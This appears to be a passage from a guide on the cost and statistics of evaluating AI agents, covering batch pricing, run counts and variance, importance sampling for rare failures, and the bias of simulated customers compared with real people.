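Providers sell slower answers at a discount because they can produce them when their computers are less busy. With a batch service, the tester submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Anthropic's *Batch processing* offers this at half the standard price. Most batches finish within an hour, and requests that the model hasn't started after 24 hours expire without charge. In a batch, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, instead of the standard $8 and $40. OpenAI's *Batch API* has the same discount and time limit, and OpenAI lists evaluations first among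 its uses.

Batches work well for tests in which each question needs one answer, but badly for agents, because every turn has to wait for a batch to finish. UK AISI's *Batch Mode* warns that agent tests can take "many hours or days" this way. The 20 calls of a refund conversation take 20 hours if each batch takes an hour, or 20 days if each takes the full 24 hours.

Google's *Flex inference* describes a middle option, also at half price, which the company recommends for work where each request depends on the previous answer. Google aims to answer flex requests in 1 to 15 minutes, but it can drop them when demand is high, and the customer must then resend them. The table below applies Google's prices to the refund test, with batch times based on Anthropic's one-hour figure.

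| Service | Token price | Wait per answer | One 20-call conversation | Cost of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | half | usually under 1 hour, at most 24 | up to about 20 hours, 20 days at worst | $310 |
| Flex | half | 1 to 15 minutes (target) | 20 minutes to 5 hours | $310 |
| Standard | full | seconds to minutes | 8 minutes | $600 |
| Priority | 75–100% more | seconds | less than 8 minutes | $1,035 to $1,180 |

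OpenAI's price range is similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $5 per million input tokens in batch or flex mode, $10 at standard speed and $20 in fast mode. Output prices ranged from $25 to $100 per million tokens.

Batch processing saves the shop $290 but delays the result by about 17 hours, if each batch takes an hour. It is worth using only if an hour's delay costs the shop less than about $17.

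Even that saving may disappear, because Anthropic keeps cached text for only five minutes, and the next turn of a batched conversation may come an hour later. With caching at standard speed, the input of the earlier 20-turn run cost as much as 24,000 full-price tokens. In a half-price batch with no caching, its 135,000 tokens would cost as much as 67,500 full-price tokens, or 2.8 times as much. The actual cost varies, since Anthropic's batch customers typically get between 30% and 98% of their input from the cache.

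The shop could instead batch only the scoring, since the judge makes one call per conversation and no call depends on another. This would cut the judge's cost from $60 to $30 and add perhaps an hour. It also wouldn't slow the shop's other work, because OpenAI and Anthropic count batch requests against separate limits. But Google's flex requests count against the customer's ordinary limit.

### What delay costs

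The biggest drawback of waiting is usually that developers learn less per week. With a nine-hour test, the shop's developer can try one change a day. If the shop reuses yesterday's set-up, rents 500 slots and skips the reading, a test takes about 96 minutes, and five fit into an eight-hour day. Suppose one change in five improves the agent. The developer then finds one improvement a week with the slow test and five with the fast one. The faster schedule requires more tests, and some judge errors go unnoticed. The shop can limit these unnoticed errors by having people read records once a week and before each release.

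Results also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues say leaderboards often lack the latest models because running a single benchmark serially can take weeks. D'Oro's team tested Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, and by December Anthropic offered four newer versions of Opus. The method and the comparisons between scenarios may still be useful, but someone choosing a model in December needs new runs.

A model may change before a slow test finishes. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name. If a test stops at a rate limit and resumes the next day, the second half may measure a different system. Running the whole test quickly reduces that risk, and repeating a few early scenarios at the end can help detect a change.

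Evaluators sometimes accept the delay. According to Hugging Face, the Princeton team had paused tests of new models by April 2026 to work on measuring reliability. That may lead to better results later, but in the meantime people choosing between new models have no score from the leaderboard.

A test result must arrive before a model's release to affect the decision to release it. The US government has a deadline of this kind under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump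 signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Thirty days is enough for many runs, even of a test like Zero Energy, where the median run took 15.4 hours. It leaves less room if the developer wants to fix a fault that testers find, because someone then has to test the new version. At ten days per round of testing and fixing, three rounds fit into 30 days and nine would have fitted into 90. At two days per round, 15 fit into 30 days. Agencies can save time by preparing in advance, and the order gives them 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmarks. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the extra 30 days.

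## Running more tests

Running more tests makes a result more precise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The table applies this to the refund agent, with a new scenario for every run. The costs exclude writing the scenarios.

| Runs | Standard error | 95% interval | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
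| 100 | 4.6 points | ±9.0 points | $60 |
| 400 | 2.3 points | ±4.5 points | $240 |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points | $960 |
| 6,400 | 0.6 points | ±1.1 points | $3,840 |

Going from 1,600 runs to 6,400 costs another $2,880 and narrows the interval by only 1.1 points on either side.

### How much agent scores vary

Most papers on agents report a score from one run of each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, checked how reliable such scores are. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software. The agent has to change the code, and automated tests check the result. They combined three openly available models with two kinds of surrounding software and two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 problems ten times,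 for a total of 60,000 runs and 25.6 billion tokens.

Scores varied across the ten passes even though nothing else changed. The gap between the best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The model Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one setup. The standard deviation, or a single pass's typical distance from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median standard deviation, a developer who ran ten passes and published the best one would overstate the agent's score by about 2.3 points on average.

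Results can still vary at temperature zero, even though the model always picks the most likely next word, because of rounding errors and the way servers group requests. In the team's own software, the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's scores rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature zero. The setting can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A tester who sets the temperature to zero to get steadier scores may therefore be testing the agent at a setting nobody would use.

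Small early differences explain much of the variation. In one case, two temperature-zero runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to Django, a web framework. One run then planned to search for a piece of code, and the other planned to check the source. The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

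These agents solved between 16% and 64% of the problems, and scores in the middle of the scale can vary the most. If an agent solves 95% of 500 problems, the standard deviation of its score is at most 1.0 point.

### How many passes a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many passes a tester needs to detect a real improvement. If one pass has a standard deviation of σ and two agents get n passes each, each agent's average has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

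By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5%. The tester also wants a good chance, say 80%, of detecting a true gain of Δ. The observed difference will be above Δ minus 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time, so Δ has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

Δ ≥ 2.8 × σ√(2/n)

n ≥ 2 × 2.8² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

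At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine passes per agent (15.7 × (1.5/2)² = 8.8, rounded up), and a 1-point gain takes 36.

| True gain | Least noisy agent (σ = 0.7) | Median (σ = 1.5) | Noisiest agent (σ = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 passes | 51 passes |
| 2 points | 2 passes | 9 passes | 13 passes |
| 5 points | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |

This growth is quadratic by the paper's formula, although the paper calls it exponential. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many passes. Nine passes over SWE-bench Verified take 4,500 runs per agent, and 36 passes take 18,000. At the June 2026 prices given earlier, one pass cost $715 with Claude 5 and $760 with GPT-5.5. Reliably detecting a 1-point difference between them would cost about $53,000 if both were as noisy as the median agent in the study.

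Comparing two agents on one pass each is unreliable. If one agent is truly 2 points better and σ is 1.5, it will still score lower about 17% of the time, and the difference will be significant only about 15% of the time. A difference must be at least 4.2 points to be significant, so any significant result that favors the better agent will overstate its advantage at least twofold.

Low scores can also make a small difference between models look large. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 106 long office tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed four of them (3.8%) and the newer GPT-5.5 completed two (1.9%), so GPT-5.5 scored half as much because of a difference of only two tasks. With credit for partly finished tasks, GPT-5.5 was ahead by 43.8 to 37.0.

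### New scenarios or more repeats

A tester with money for 1,000 runs can use 1,000 scenarios once each or 100 scenarios ten times each. For the refund agent, N scenarios with K runs each give

variance of the estimate = (0.12 + 0.09/K) / N

Repeating each scenario reduces the variance from chance within a scenario (the 0.09), but not the variance from which scenarios the shop picked (the 0.12). With 1,000 scenarios run once each, the standard error is 1.4 points. With 100 scenarios run ten times each, it is 3.6 points, and unlimited repeats would only bring it down to 3.5.

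For a given number of runs, then, new scenarios are always better. But a run costs $0.60, while a new scenario costs $20 to write. To find the best balance, let A be the variance between scenarios, B the variance between repeats, s the cost of a new scenario and c the cost of a run. Each scenario costs s + cK in total, so a budget M pays for N = M / (s + cK) scenarios. Substituting this into the variance gives

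(A + B/K) × (s + cK) / M = (As + Bc + AcK + Bs/K) / M

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

K = √( (B × s) / (A × c) )

For the refund agent, K = √((0.09 × 20) / (0.12 × 0.60)) = 5. The next table shows what $2,300 buys.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
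| 1 | 111 | 111 | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 88 | 880 | 3.8 points |
| 25 | 65 | 1,625 | 4.4 points |

The shop doesn't need to find the exact best K, since five and ten runs per scenario are almost equally good. The price of a scenario matters more. At $15 each, the best K is about 4. At $0.60, the formula gives 0.87, so the shop should run each scenario once and spend the rest of its budget on new ones. That price is realistic when language models write the scenarios, as they did for SecProbe at about $0.64 each. A shop that wants to measure pass^k still needs at least k runs of each scenario.

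If the shop only cares about its existing 100 scenarios, the 0.12 drops out and the variance is 0.09 / (N × K). Ten runs of each scenario then reduce the standard error to 0.9 points, and further repeats keep reducing it.

The power calculation above concerns a fixed set of this kind, the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of them, so the outcome of a single attempt at a problem had a variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, which implies a variance between attempts at the same problem of 500 × 0.015² = 0.113, half the total. Averaging ten passes therefore cuts the standard error on these 500 problems from 1.5 points to 0.5. If the 500 are a random sample of all programming problems, the standard error for all such problems only falls from 2.1 points to 1.6.

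Repeats also make it easy to overstate precision. If the shop runs 100 scenarios ten times each and treats the results as 1,000 independent outcomes, it will calculate a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 3.6. Its 95% intervals will then contain the agent's true success rate on refund requests only 57% of the time.

### Varying the starting conditions

The outcome of a run can also depend on details that the scenario doesn't specify. In D'Oro and colleagues' tests of simulated Android apps, each of the 387 scenarios could start from thousands of configurations, with different account data, colours and opening screens. The team drew configurations at random and made 20 runs per scenario.

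Some of these details had a surprisingly large effect. When two configurations differed only in visual theme, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate differed by 16 points on average, though part of that is presumably chance. In simulations of whole tests, 95% intervals that allowed only for chance variation between repeats contained the true score 17% of the time. Also allowing for variation between configurations raised this to 56%, and including variation between scenarios raised it to 95%.

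The usual confidence interval formula, which gives zero width when every run ends the same way, is also unreliable with few runs. In the team's simulations, its intervals from three runs contained the true rate only 25% of the time. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927, contains the true rate about as often as its confidence level implies. After three successes in three runs, it spans 44% to 100%.

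D'Oro and colleagues acknowledge that their method costs much more than testing from one fixed starting point. They argue that the expense is justified because repeating one configuration precisely measures the wrong thing. Their best evidence is a small script that replays a leading model's successful run click by click, without reading the screen.

| Benchmark | Leading model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
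| OSWorld (fixed start) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (fixed start) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (varied start) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script did better than the model it copied on the fixed benchmarks because it could store one success from several attempts. Repeating the tests more times would only have made the estimate of its score more precise.

The defence is convincing, and the extra expense may be smaller than it sounds. Testers don't have to run all 3.2 million configurations, and most of the extra money goes into building the software that generates and checks them. Once that software exists, running a new configuration costs about as much as repeating an old one.

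### Running both versions on the same scenarios

When two versions of the refund agent are tested on the same scenarios, some of the variation in difficulty cancels. How much depends on the correlation between their success rates across scenarios, where 1 means that the rates rise and fall together exactly. If the correlation is 0.9, the variance of the true difference is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.024 per scenario, a tenth of the 0.24 that separate scenarios would give. Luck adds 0.09 for each version, or 0.18 in total, and does not cancel.

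To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, the shop needs N = 2.8² × V / 0.05² scenarios, where V is the total variance per scenario.

| Design | Scenarios to write | Runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scenarios, one run each | 2,638 | 2,638 | $54,343 |
| Shared scenarios, one run per version | 641 | 1,282 | $13,589 |
| Shared scenarios, 11 runs per version | 127 | 2,794 | $4,216 |

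Sharing scenarios halves the number of runs and cuts the number of scenarios by three quarters. Repeats are then better value, because the variance between scenarios is so small. The formula gives a best K of 11 when the variance is 0.18 from luck and 0.024 between scenarios, and a pair of runs costs $1.20. The third design has more than twice as many runs as the second, but costs less than a third as much.

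A shop that already has 100 scenarios can't expect to detect small improvements in how the agent handles requests in general. With ten runs per version on each scenario, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5.7 points. Those 2,000 runs cost $1,200.

Pairing doesn't reduce the nine passes needed to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, because both agents already attempt the same 500 problems and all the remaining variance is due to chance. In a driving simulator, a tester can sometimes control for chance as well by giving both versions the same random traffic. This works less well with simulated customers, whose replies change once the two versions say different things.

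### When no failures appear

The 3/n rule from the impostor example, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure, assumes that the runs are independent. Repeats of the same scenario aren't, so they count for less than runs of new scenarios. Suppose 1% of scenarios always make the agent fail and the rest never do. A test with 300 scenarios has a 95% chance of including at least one that fails. A test that runs 30 scenarios ten times each also has 300 runs, but only a 26% chance of including one.

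A good agent can also fail this kind of test through bad luck. Suppose the shop requires 300 clean runs before release, to show a failure rate below 1%. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs is ten times better than that, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the test. The shop could instead allow one failure in 475 runs, which would support the same claim and reject the good agent only 8% of the time, at an extra cost of $105. The shop has to choose the rule in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good requires different formulas.

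Even cheap simulation becomes too expensive when failures are very rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully will give about one harmful answer a day. Showing that the refund agent fails less than once in a million runs would take three million runs without a failure and cost $1.8 million.

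### Testing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. The tester runs dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then weights each result to correct for this. The weight is the case's share of real use divided by its share of the test.

Suppose one customer in 1,000 is an impostor, the agent pays 5% of impostors, and the shop makes half of its simulated customers impostors.

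| Customer | Share of real customers | Share of test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
| Genuine | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

In 1,000 runs, the shop would see about 500 impostors and 25 wrongful payments. The estimated rate among all customers is 25 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The standard error is about a fifth of that estimate. The test would cost $600. Ordinary sampling would need about 513,000 runs, at a cost of $308,000, for the same precision.

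The saving depends on knowing which kinds of customer lead to wrongful payments. Suppose the agent also makes a wrongful payment to one genuine customer in 10,000. Because most customers are genuine, these payments would triple the true rate to about 1.5 in 10,000. But the test includes only about 500 genuine customers, so it would have a 95% chance of missing the problem. The shop would then report a rate three times too low, with a misleadingly small error bar. In the other 5% of tests, a single such payment would multiply the estimate by about 40. The method is correct on average over many tests, but any one test can be badly wrong.

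### Evidence from self-driving cars

Engineers have used importance sampling on self-driving cars for about a decade. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) simulated human drivers cutting in front of an automated car. They needed 2,000 to 20,000 times less driving to estimate how often crashes, injuries and near misses happen.

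A single cut-in is a simple event, though, and *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic because the variance grows so much. Each altered decision by any car changes a run's weight, and after hundreds of these changes a few runs can dominate the estimate.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by changing very little of the simulated traffic's behaviour. Traffic behaves normally until one nearby car has a chance to do something dangerous, and then only that car's behaviour changes. The changes affected less than 2% of nearby cars' manoeuvres. The researchers tested two driving programs on 400-metre stretches of motorway until the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

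| Driving program | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Trained by trial and error | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

The trained program crashed in 4.6% of the altered tests. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the rate in normal traffic, one crash in 1.54 million miles. Computing time on 500 processor cores fell from 65 hours to less than 20 seconds. Choosing the dangerous moments required a rough model of how the tested car would react, and a worse model would have made the test slower.

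Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, build an independent safety test on this method. They cite a finding that more than 90% of self-driving crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The refund agent's mistakes with genuine customers present the same difficulty. The researchers therefore add a separate test of ordinary driving skills, such as following another car.

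*Part II* (2026) applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system had 6 of the 14 skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The 2025 version of the study reports about 3,500 simulated drives, which took 936 hours on several cloud machines. Crashes were so common that ordinary simulation would also have found many. The method saves much more simulation when a car is nearly as safe as a human driver.

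### Rare behaviour in language models

Language models can give a harmful answer to a request they almost always refuse. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

To estimate such rates with fewer answers, the researchers draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and about 500 are enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000. The saving is much smaller than for self-driving cars, but it could still cut the cost of a $10,000 test to between $500 and $1,000.

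The method has only been shown to work on single answers from small models that don't reason before answering. It also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which most outside testers don't have. The judge's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, there will be ten false alarms for every real failure.

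The copy also has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for producing realistic examples of rare behaviour. Its reference was a billion answers from a small model, and the behaviours had probabilities from one in ten to one in 100,000. None of the methods combined low compute with high accuracy. The low-compute methods stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls. Retraining the model on real examples kept improving accuracy, but took about a million calls to catch up with them.

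*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied even rarer events, down to one in a billion, in very small models. Importance sampling over inputs often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The paper's alternative divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, and a tester can estimate each step with a modest number of samples. The best method depended on the penalty for each kind of mistake. A method that tended to overestimate did well when underestimates carried a heavy penalty, as they might in a safety test.

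### Forecasting failures before they appear

Another option is to forecast rare failures from a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

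Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent, from −6 to −3. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, each further tenfold increase halves it again. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a 10⁻¹·⁵ chance, or about 3%, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵ chance, or about 18%. A developer could forecast this risk from a 1,000-query test that produced no failures.

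The researchers fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extend it. They tried this on Claude models, using queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This accuracy is crude, but it may be enough to decide whether a risk deserves more testing. Across the misuse tests, the forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

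The forecasts assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but people trying to misuse a model will look for wording that works. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword one harmful request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from under one in a million to 19%. They could still predict the worst cases among new requests fairly well, but those requests were rewordings of the same kind.

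### When more runs stop helping

None of these methods removes bias. If the shop has the wrong figure for how common impostors are, every importance-sampling estimate will be wrong too. For example, if the shop assumes 0.1% and the true share is 0.2%, the estimate will be half what it should be, no matter how many runs the shop does.

Bias can become the main source of error after relatively few runs. In the earlier example with overly patient simulated customers, the bias was 5 points. The variance due to chance, 0.21/n, equals the squared bias, 0.05², at n = 84. The first 84 runs cost about $50, and after that most of the error comes from the customers' patience.

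More runs also make the interval less reliable. A 95% interval around the simulated success rate contains the real one 81% of the time with 100 runs, but only 7% of the time with 1,000. Before paying for the extra 900 runs, the shop should spend some of the $540 on people to play the customers, to measure the bias.

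## Cheaper tests with simpler simulators

The shop pays $12 for a run in which a trained person plays the customer and $0.60 for one in which a language model does. Savings like this usually come from leaving something out of the simulation, which is safe only if the missing part doesn't affect the result. Realistic punctuation can probably be left out. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found dashes in 59% of one simulated customer's messages and only 1.7% of people's, but a refund agent should handle both equally well. Patience matters more, because an agent has more chances to succeed with a customer who never gives up.

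### What simple simulators leave out

A smaller model can simulate the customer at lower cost, but its mistakes can raise or lower the agent's score. If it leaves out half of what the customer wanted, the agent will fail through no fault of its own. If it gives the order number, email address and preferred form of refund in its opening message, the test can't show whether the agent would have asked for them. Zhou and colleagues even saw small models open the conversation by introducing themselves as the customer service agent.

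Tools that return canned answers take less work to build than working copies, but they can make test results wrong. If the shop's mock order lookup returns the same valid order whatever the agent types, an agent that mistypes the order number still gets the right details, and the test misses the error. If nobody prepared an answer for searches by email address, an agent that reasonably tries one fails a task it could have completed in the real shop. Canned tools also don't keep track of earlier calls, so an agent that pays the same refund twice gets two confirmations, where a real payment system would reject the second request.

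A road simulator can give the car's software the exact position of every pedestrian and vehicle. This is cheaper and faster than generating camera images and laser measurements, but it doesn't test whether the software can detect them. Suppose the software fails to detect one in 10,000 pedestrians who step into the road, reacts badly to one in 100,000 of those it does detect, and hits the pedestrian in both cases. With exact positions supplied, only the bad reactions occur, so the simulated collision rate is about one-eleventh of the real one. An engineer choosing between two ways of merging into traffic may still learn all they need from this simulator if both rely equally on the sensors.

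### When the biased test is more accurate

A cheap test with a known flaw can still beat an accurate one that the tester can barely afford. Let b be the bias of the cheap test, v the variance of a single run, c the cheap price, C the expensive price and B the budget. The mean squared errors are

cheap test: b² + v × c / B

expensive test: v × C / B

They are equal when

B = v × (C − c) / b²

For the refund agent, take v as 0.21 for both tests and b as the 5 points that overly patient customers added in the earlier example. The break-even budget is 0.21 × 11.40 / 0.0025, or about $958. (Runs with people vary slightly more at a 65% success rate, which would raise it to about $1,040.)

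| Budget | Simulated runs | Typical error | Human-played runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 100 | 6.8 points | 5 | 20.5 points |
| $240 | 400 | 5.5 points | 20 | 10.2 points |
| $958 | about 1,600 | 5.1 points | 80 | 5.1 points |
| $2,400 | 4,000 | 5.1 points | 200 | 3.2 points |
| $6,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 points | 500 | 2.0 points |

Simulated customers give the more accurate estimate when the budget is below $958, and people do when it is above. This break-even budget depends only on the difference between the two prices, so adding $20 to both for writing a new scenario doesn't change it, although $958 then buys only 30 human-played runs or 46 simulated ones.

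The break-even budget depends heavily on the bias, because the formula squares it. If the bias were 2 points, simulation would be more accurate than testing with people for budgets up to almost $6,000. If it were 10 points, simulation would be more accurate only up to $239.

The simulated test's confidence interval still doesn't include the bias, so a shop that relies on the result should add its best guess of the bias to the interval.

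That guess is hard to make because, at the break-even budget, the chance error of the human-played runs is about as large as the bias. A team with a smaller budget therefore can't measure the bias reliably on its own. It could still buy a few human-played runs to correct the simulated ones, but it needs evidence from larger studies to judge whether 5 points is realistic.

### How simulated customers differ from people

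Zhou and colleagues published the largest comparison so far in March 2026. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench, the benchmark with the imaginary shop and airline, and had 31 language models play the same parts. The people and the models all talked to the same GPT-5.2-based agent in the same 165 scenarios. Three separate groups of people covered every scenario, so the results also show how much people differ from one another.

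The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures of similarity to people. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives at once, requests for clarification, and reactions when things go wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates, and the sixth compares the ratings customers gave the agent afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

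The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than with people, which the paper calls an "easy mode". In a scenario about returning an air purifier, GPT-4o gave its details in full sentences and finished in three turns. The person typed a name and postcode, couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight turns. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

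*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar habit outside customer service. It compared 2,124 conversations between people and an AI assistant with 1,856 in which language models played the user, covering travel, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. On every subject except gifts, the simulated users were more likely to ask for a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work through the problem step by step.

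If the shop's simulator were as lenient as the most lenient ones in Zhou and colleagues' study, its bias would be about 14 points, and the break-even budget would fall to $119. Ten conversations with people would then be as accurate as 200 simulated ones.

### Too easy or too hard?

Simulated customers don't always make the agent look better. In *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026), Preethi Seshadri and colleagues also used τ-bench, with an agent built on GPT-4o. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop scenarios was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this 9-point difference is chance, since each figure averages three passes whose scores varied by about 3 points.

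They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers in 18 scenarios. They chose these by running every shop scenario five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picking three scenarios for each number of successes, from zero to five. The agent's success rate on the 18 was therefore exactly 50% in simulation, compared with 45.2% with American participants. The gaps were larger within some groups of scenarios, and they went in both directions. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the scenarios it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%.

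Zhou and colleagues mostly found simulation too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues found it too hard on the most difficult scenarios and too easy on moderate ones. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how Seshadri's team chose scenarios. A scenario with a true simulated success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the group that "always failed" must include some scenarios in which the agent could sometimes succeed. That group's success rate would probably rise on a second test, whether the customer was simulated or human. The studies also used different agents, simulators and scenarios, and neither tested which of these differences matters. The shop would therefore be wrong to subtract a fixed number of points from every simulated result.

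The bias also depends on who the real customers are. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate. With Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, the rate was 39.4%, so simulation overstated the agent's performance by more than 10 percentage points. A shop that checked its simulator only against the first group could wrongly conclude that the simulator was unbiased.

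Simulation can also point developers towards the wrong faults. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated conversations but only 24% of the real ones, where the customer was usually responsible. Real customers misread their instructions or carry out only part of them. A good agent would catch some of these mistakes, but a developer who reads only simulated failures will rarely see them.

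### Does a better model make a better customer?

Paying for a stronger model doesn't reliably make the simulated customer more realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 for similarity to people, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 69.5, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. More capable models were more realistic only within OpenAI's GPT series. The shop may therefore be able to use a cheaper model to simulate customers without making them less realistic.

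Small models trained specifically to imitate people did worse, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to their imitating human awkwardness realistically.

A simulator can have a high similarity score and still bias the success rate, because the score includes features, such as dashes, that may not affect the outcome. To compare success rates, the researchers grouped the scenarios by difficulty and averaged the gaps between simulated customers and people. The average gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 11.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1, although DeepSeek had the higher similarity score. That difference is within the noise. Different groups of people were 8.1 points apart on the same measure, so part of any simulator's gap comes from the small number of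 conversations per scenario. Someone who only wants an accurate success rate can use this measure and ignore the overall score.

Rewriting the instructions is another cheap remedy, with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before. Its similarity score on 50 scenarios fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29. Seshadri and colleagues had more success when they told the simulated customer just to be less polite, and the gap shrank for some of the groups it had represented worst.

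### Does the bias cancel in a comparison?

A common defence of cheap simulators is that their bias doesn't matter when a tester only wants to know which of two systems is better. For systems X and Y,

measured difference = true difference + (bias for X − bias for Y)

plus chance. The defence is correct if the simulator flatters both systems equally. Suppose the shop fixes a mistake in how its agent calculates refunds. Patience has nothing to do with arithmetic, so simulated customers might raise the success rate of the old version from 65% to 70% and that of the new version from 69% to 74%. Both tests show a 4-point improvement.

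Suppose the new version asks the customer six questions before doing anything, while the old version looks up the order itself. Simulated customers answer all six, but some real customers give up.

| | Asks six questions | Looks up the order |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | 74% | 70% |
| People | 62% | 66% |
| Bias | 12 points | 4 points |

The simulated test ranks the two versions in the wrong order, and adding scenarios makes this error more likely. With the variances from the earlier paired example, the worse version comes out ahead about 81% of the time if both versions face the same 100 scenarios once each, and more than 99% of the time with 1,000 scenarios.

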